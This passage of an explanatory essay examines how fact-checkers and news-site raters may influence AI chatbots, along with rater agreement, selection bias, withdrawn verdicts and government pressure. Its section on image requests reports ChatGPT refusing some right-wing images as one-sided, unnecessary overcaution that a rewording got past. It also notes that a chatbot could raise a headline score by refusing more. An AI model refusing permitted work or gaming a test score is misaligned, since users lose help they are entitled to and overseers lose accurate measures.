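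OpenAI has published TruthfulQA scores for InstructGPT and GPT-4, and DeepMind tested an early model, Gopher, on FEVER. A developer that tracks these scores will probably prefer training methods that raise them, so the tests can indirectly influence a model. But no leading developer appears to have announced that it trains its chatbot to match PolitiFact's verdicts. Fact-checkers' articles are on the open web, so bulk training text presumably includes many of them, along with the claims they dispute.

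Site ratings are a second possible route. NewsGuard's journalists score each site from 0 to 100 on nine weighted criteria, such as whether it repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) puts the number of rated websites at 12,765. WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026) reports that NewsGuard's customers include AI companies, which want to know where they are more likely to find trustworthy information. How these companies use the ratings is mostly undocumented. A company could respond to a low score by removing the site from its training text or lowering its rank in retrieval, or the score could have no effect.

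Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rate news sites. The average correlation was 0.79 between two models' ratings, but only 0.50 between the models' ratings and those of human experts. Models that had simply absorbed the experts' ratings would reproduce them more closely, so the similarity among the models seems to come from more than professional ratings alone.

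Studies of models' trust rely on some of the same rating bodies. Schuster and colleagues built their fictional newspaper names from a list by Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating site, but did not use its ratings, so bias in those ratings could not have affected the results. Khan and colleagues used AllSides to label articles as left, centre or right. If some labels were wrong, their finding that models follow an outlet's name would still hold, but their finding that models favour the left and centre might not. Peterson's explanation of that lean depends even more on the raters, because it uses Ad Fontes' reliability scores.

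Usage policies may also bring fact-checkers' judgments into safety training. Google's policy for its AI products, as revised in December 2024, bans misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices when someone makes them "in order to deceive". Developers also train models to refuse requests that break such rules. The policy does not specify who decides what is misleading, so the idea that fact-checkers do is an inference.

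The role of outside testers is better documented. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 (2023) reports that more than 50 experts tried to provoke harmful answers before release, and lists misinformation among their fields. OpenAI used their findings to improve the model, but acknowledged that its choice of testers probably favoured the risks that worry academics and AI companies, and influenced how the testers probed the model's politics. This is close to what the class critics allege, although the card does not identify any answer that changed because of a misinformation expert's politics.

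NewsGuard tests chatbots as well as selling data to their developers, which gives it a commercial interest in finding problems. In August 2025 it reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims in 35% of replies, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts that they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share of replies that rejected the false claim therefore rose too:

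2024: 100 − 18 − 31 = 51%
2025: 100 − 35 − 0 = 65%

A developer that cared only about the headline figure could improve it by making its chatbot refuse more questions.

The last route, referral to official pages, is the easiest to observe. Before the 2024 American election, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by the association of state election officials. ChatGPT gave about a million such referrals in the final month. Officials decide where a polling station is and when it closes, so deferring to them on these questions is hard to fault. Referring a user to a health agency is easier to fault when the user is asking whether that agency is right.

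### Three images ChatGPT would not make

Critics most directly cite *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025). In early 2024, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel asked ChatGPT for images of 19 political themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. It made all the left-wing images but refused three right-wing ones, on racial and ethnic equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people. When they asked why, they got the reply that such an image could "propagate stereotypes, misinformation, or bias".

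The researchers then asked ChatGPT to write a story about an academic who requests the same image, and to generate the image itself. ChatGPT complied. When the subject was racial equality, its story described an American flag, a bald eagle and a diverse group of people in debate. None of the stories or images appeared to contain anything offensive.

The refusals were therefore one-sided and probably unnecessary, but they are weak evidence of fact-checkers' influence. A picture of a conservative view of equality contains no claim that PolitiFact could rate, and a model's explanation of its refusal does not reliably identify the cause. Motoki and colleagues also had GPT-4 write right-wing essays on the same themes, so its training had not stopped it from expressing those views. Changing "right-wing" to "moderate right-wing" was enough to get the images, which suggests a crude filter more than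 a considered judgement about misinformation.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes closer to testing how a model treats misinformation. The researchers asked questions containing false assumptions about German politics. GPT rejected false claims connected with the far-right AfD more strongly than those connected with other parties, even on some subjects where it had little knowledge. Where its knowledge was good, it did nearly as well with the left-wing party Die Linke (52%) as with the AfD (57%). Rejecting these claims was correct, but a model that does so without relevant knowledge may be reacting to the party's name, and could reject a true claim for the same reason.

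Nobody appears to have repeated the image test on 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, which gave models the same requests about paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. GPT-5.5 wrote a critique of Christianity that covered ten kinds of harm, but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam. It offered to criticise particular doctrines and practices instead, and did not mention misinformation.

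The study also scored how evenly each model framed the two subjects in a pair, with 100% meaning no detectable bias. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 41%. Among the leading systems, xAI's models scored both highest and lowest, with 47% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 25% for Grok 4.3. These models still framed subjects unevenly, though GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. The study's separate helpfulness score averages both sides, so it cannot show whether models still refuse right-wing requests more often.

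### How far the checkers agree

Fact-checkers mostly agree when they check the same thing. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had rated. After the researchers adjusted for small differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted.

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker rarely chose the same statements during the 2016 presidential campaign. When they did, they agreed well on outright falsehoods but poorly on statements in the middle of the scale. The professionals in the study of Grok and Perplexity also often disagreed about posts on X. Agreement therefore depends on how clear-cut the claims are and how finely the raters have to grade them. A model trained to tell "half true" from "mostly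 false" would partly learn one newsroom's habits, while one trained to recognise plain falsehoods would learn a fairly consistent standard.

Ratings of whole sites are also fairly consistent. Lin, Lasser and colleagues compared six sets of ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that they generally correlated highly. Some of this agreement may come from copying. The Iffy.news list, for example, is based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

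Both the left and the right have accused NewsGuard of bias. It gave the website of the pro-Trump network Newsmax 20 points out of 100, and Newsmax calls the company a tool for depriving conservative media of advertising. The left-leaning Consortium News sued over its low rating, and a court dismissed the case in 2025. In its defence, NewsGuard points out that it rates Fox News above MSNBC and the conservative *Daily Caller* above the liberal *Daily Kos*. These examples show that it doesn't rate every conservative outlet below every liberal one, but NewsGuard chose them itself. Complaints from both sides also do not prove that its ratings are balanced.

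### Which claims get checked

A fact-checker can rate every statement correctly and still give a misleading picture of who tells the truth. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and a fact-checker examines 50 from each. It picks the first party's most suspicious-sounding statements, and 40 prove false. It picks a more ordinary mix from the second party, and 15 prove false. In the published ratings, the first party appears to be wrong 80% of the time and the second 30%, although the true figure for both is 10%.

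The political scientist Eric Ostermeier examined a year of PolitiFact's ratings from 2010 and early 2011. PolitiFact had checked similar numbers of statements from each party, but gave one of its two lowest ratings to 39% of the Republicans' statements and 12% of the Democrats'. Republicans may have made more false statements that year, or the editors may have selected the two parties' statements differently. Ratings of hand-picked statements cannot show which explanation is right, but ratings of a random sample from each party could. LIAR lists each speaker's party alongside the statement, so a model trained on it could learn such a difference as if it were a fact about the parties.

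Studies of what people share avoid part of this problem. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that conservatives on Twitter shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. This held even when a politically balanced group of ordinary people, or Republicans alone, rated the sites. Unequal rates of account suspension or chatbot correction therefore don't by themselves prove that the checkers are biased.

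### Two withdrawn verdicts

In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan told Fox News viewers that the COVID-19 virus was made in a laboratory. PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire", its lowest rating, partly because the researchers it consulted were sure that nobody could have manipulated the virus. In May 2021 it withdrew the verdict, noting that the researchers' view had become more widely disputed, and called the claim "unsupported by evidence and in dispute".

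PolitiFact had checked a claim that someone engineered the virus, not whether a natural virus escaped from a laboratory. A reader or model that applied the rating to both would also have dismissed a laboratory accident. The original verdict was too confident even about engineering, although American intelligence agencies had rejected that idea too. PolitiFact mistook some scientists' certainty for the evidence, and a chatbot can do the same with an institution's statement.

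The correction would also have been hard to pass on to a model. A dataset compiled in early 2021 would have recorded "Pants on Fire", and copies already downloaded would not have changed in May. None of LIAR's six labels fits PolitiFact's new position, because they all describe how true a claim is. FEVER's third label, for claims that the evidence does not settle, would have suited it better.

A fact-check can be withdrawn even when its verdict was right. In 2019 three doctors reviewed a claim by the anti-abortion group Live Action that abortion is never medically necessary, and rated it inaccurate. Facebook removed the fact-check after four Republican senators complained. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets standards for the profession, later criticised two of the reviewers for not disclosing their positions in advocacy organisations but upheld the rating, according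 to The New Republic. A model trained only on the removal would have been wrong about the claim.

### Falsehoods and misleading truths

Researchers disagree about whether misinformation means only plainly false content, such as an invented news story, or also includes content that is accurate but misleading, for example because it leaves out context.

In *Misinformation researchers are wrong* (2024), Dan Williams, who expects chatbots to spread expert opinion, objects to the broad definition of misinformation. He thinks misinformation in the narrow sense is fairly rare in Western countries and mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Misleading content is common, including in respected newspapers and scientific papers. Identifying it requires deciding which omitted facts matter, and Williams thinks experts' politics and interests will affect that decision. He accepts that misleading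 content does harm, but doubts that there can be a neutral science of it.

The best reply is *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024), which estimated how much posts about COVID-19 vaccines reduced Americans' intention to get vaccinated. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered it by about 0.05 percentage points, because few people saw them. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubt lowered it by about 2.28 points, or 46 times as much, so a definition of misinformation that covers only posts flagged as false would miss most of the effect. One of the most viewed unflagged posts was an accurate *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, which many readers probably took as evidence that the vaccine was dangerous.

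Williams could accept these figures and keep his objection. The study measured how posts affected people's intentions, which an accurate, balanced report of a real side effect would also lower. Calling the *Tribune* story misleading requires a further judgement about what it should have included. Other researchers, including Ullrich Ecker and Sander van der Linden, reply that some claims are false beyond reasonable doubt, and that people can learn to recognise manipulative techniques such as false dilemmas. The first point supports only the narrow definition. The second is more useful, though honest writers sometimes use the same techniques.

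Critics of biased chatbots also need a broad definition of misinformation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* lists 38 techniques by which a model can slant an answer, many of which require no false statement. In one example, a speech "was received well" but contained controversial claims, and reversing the order of those two facts changes the impression. The study applies its list to both subjects in each pair, which partly answers Williams's worry about bias, but a judge still has to decide which subjects are comparable.

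The choice of definition affects how a chatbot handles a claim such as "Research links fluoride to lower IQ". A model trained on the narrow definition would let the claim stand because it is true, while one trained on the broad definition would add that the research concerns higher doses. By the same standard, when the second model cites an association's statement that fluoridation is "safe and effective", it should add that the dental benefit has shrunk. If it adds context only to claims by fluoridation's opponents, the critics are right that it is partial. Researchers could count how often models do this.

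### Meta's decision

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using fact-checkers in the United States and rely on users' notes instead, saying the old system produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship". The decision matters to fact-checkers everywhere because many depend on Meta for funding. The New Republic cites an IFCN survey of 93 fact-checking organisations in which Meta's programme supplied 45.2% of their income in 2022. If many of these organisations close, models will find fewer recent fact-checks when they search the web.

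The programme continued in other countries, but in September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. AFP's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* reports that more than 1.4 million people take part in the American version. Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds, urged Meta not to treat notes as a substitute for fact-checking, according to AFP's *Le conseil de surveillance de Meta demande de ne pas remplacer le fact-checking*. Meta has given no date for the change. AFP has an interest in the outcome because Meta pays it to check facts.

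### Government pressure on the raters

Fact-checkers cannot remove posts, because the platform decides what to do with their verdicts. Governments have more power over platforms, and critics fairly object to how the Biden administration used it. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that administration officials had pressed Meta for months to censor some COVID-19 content, including humour. A federal appeals court found in 2023 that several agencies had probably violated the First Amendment through such contacts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the contacts were lawful.

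The Trump administration has since used government power against the raters. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records going back to its founding in 2018. That September, the FTC approved a merger of two advertising groups on the condition that the new company would not rely on ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. The FTC denies that its demand was retaliation.

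The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026, after three more advertising companies accepted similar terms. A judge refused to suspend the FTC's measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. An appeals court heard the case on 6 October, as Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

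Smaller groups have suffered more. The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit that listed risky sites for advertisers, says it lost about $1 million in funding and shrank from 22 staff to four because of the FTC's investigation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. The FTC later withdrew its investigative demand to the group as well.

In December 2025 the State Department told officers to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to seek to exclude those responsible for "censorship". In July 2026 a federal judge, James Boasberg, suspended the wider policy because it probably discriminated by viewpoint (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026, *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*).

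The advertising settlements do not stop AI companies from buying site ratings. A developer that sells to the government might still drop NewsGuard to avoid trouble, which would change its model's sources for reasons unrelated to NewsGuard's accuracy. Outsiders could not easily detect this, because developers rarely disclose which ratings they use or where. Publishing that information would also let critics check how much influence the raters had.
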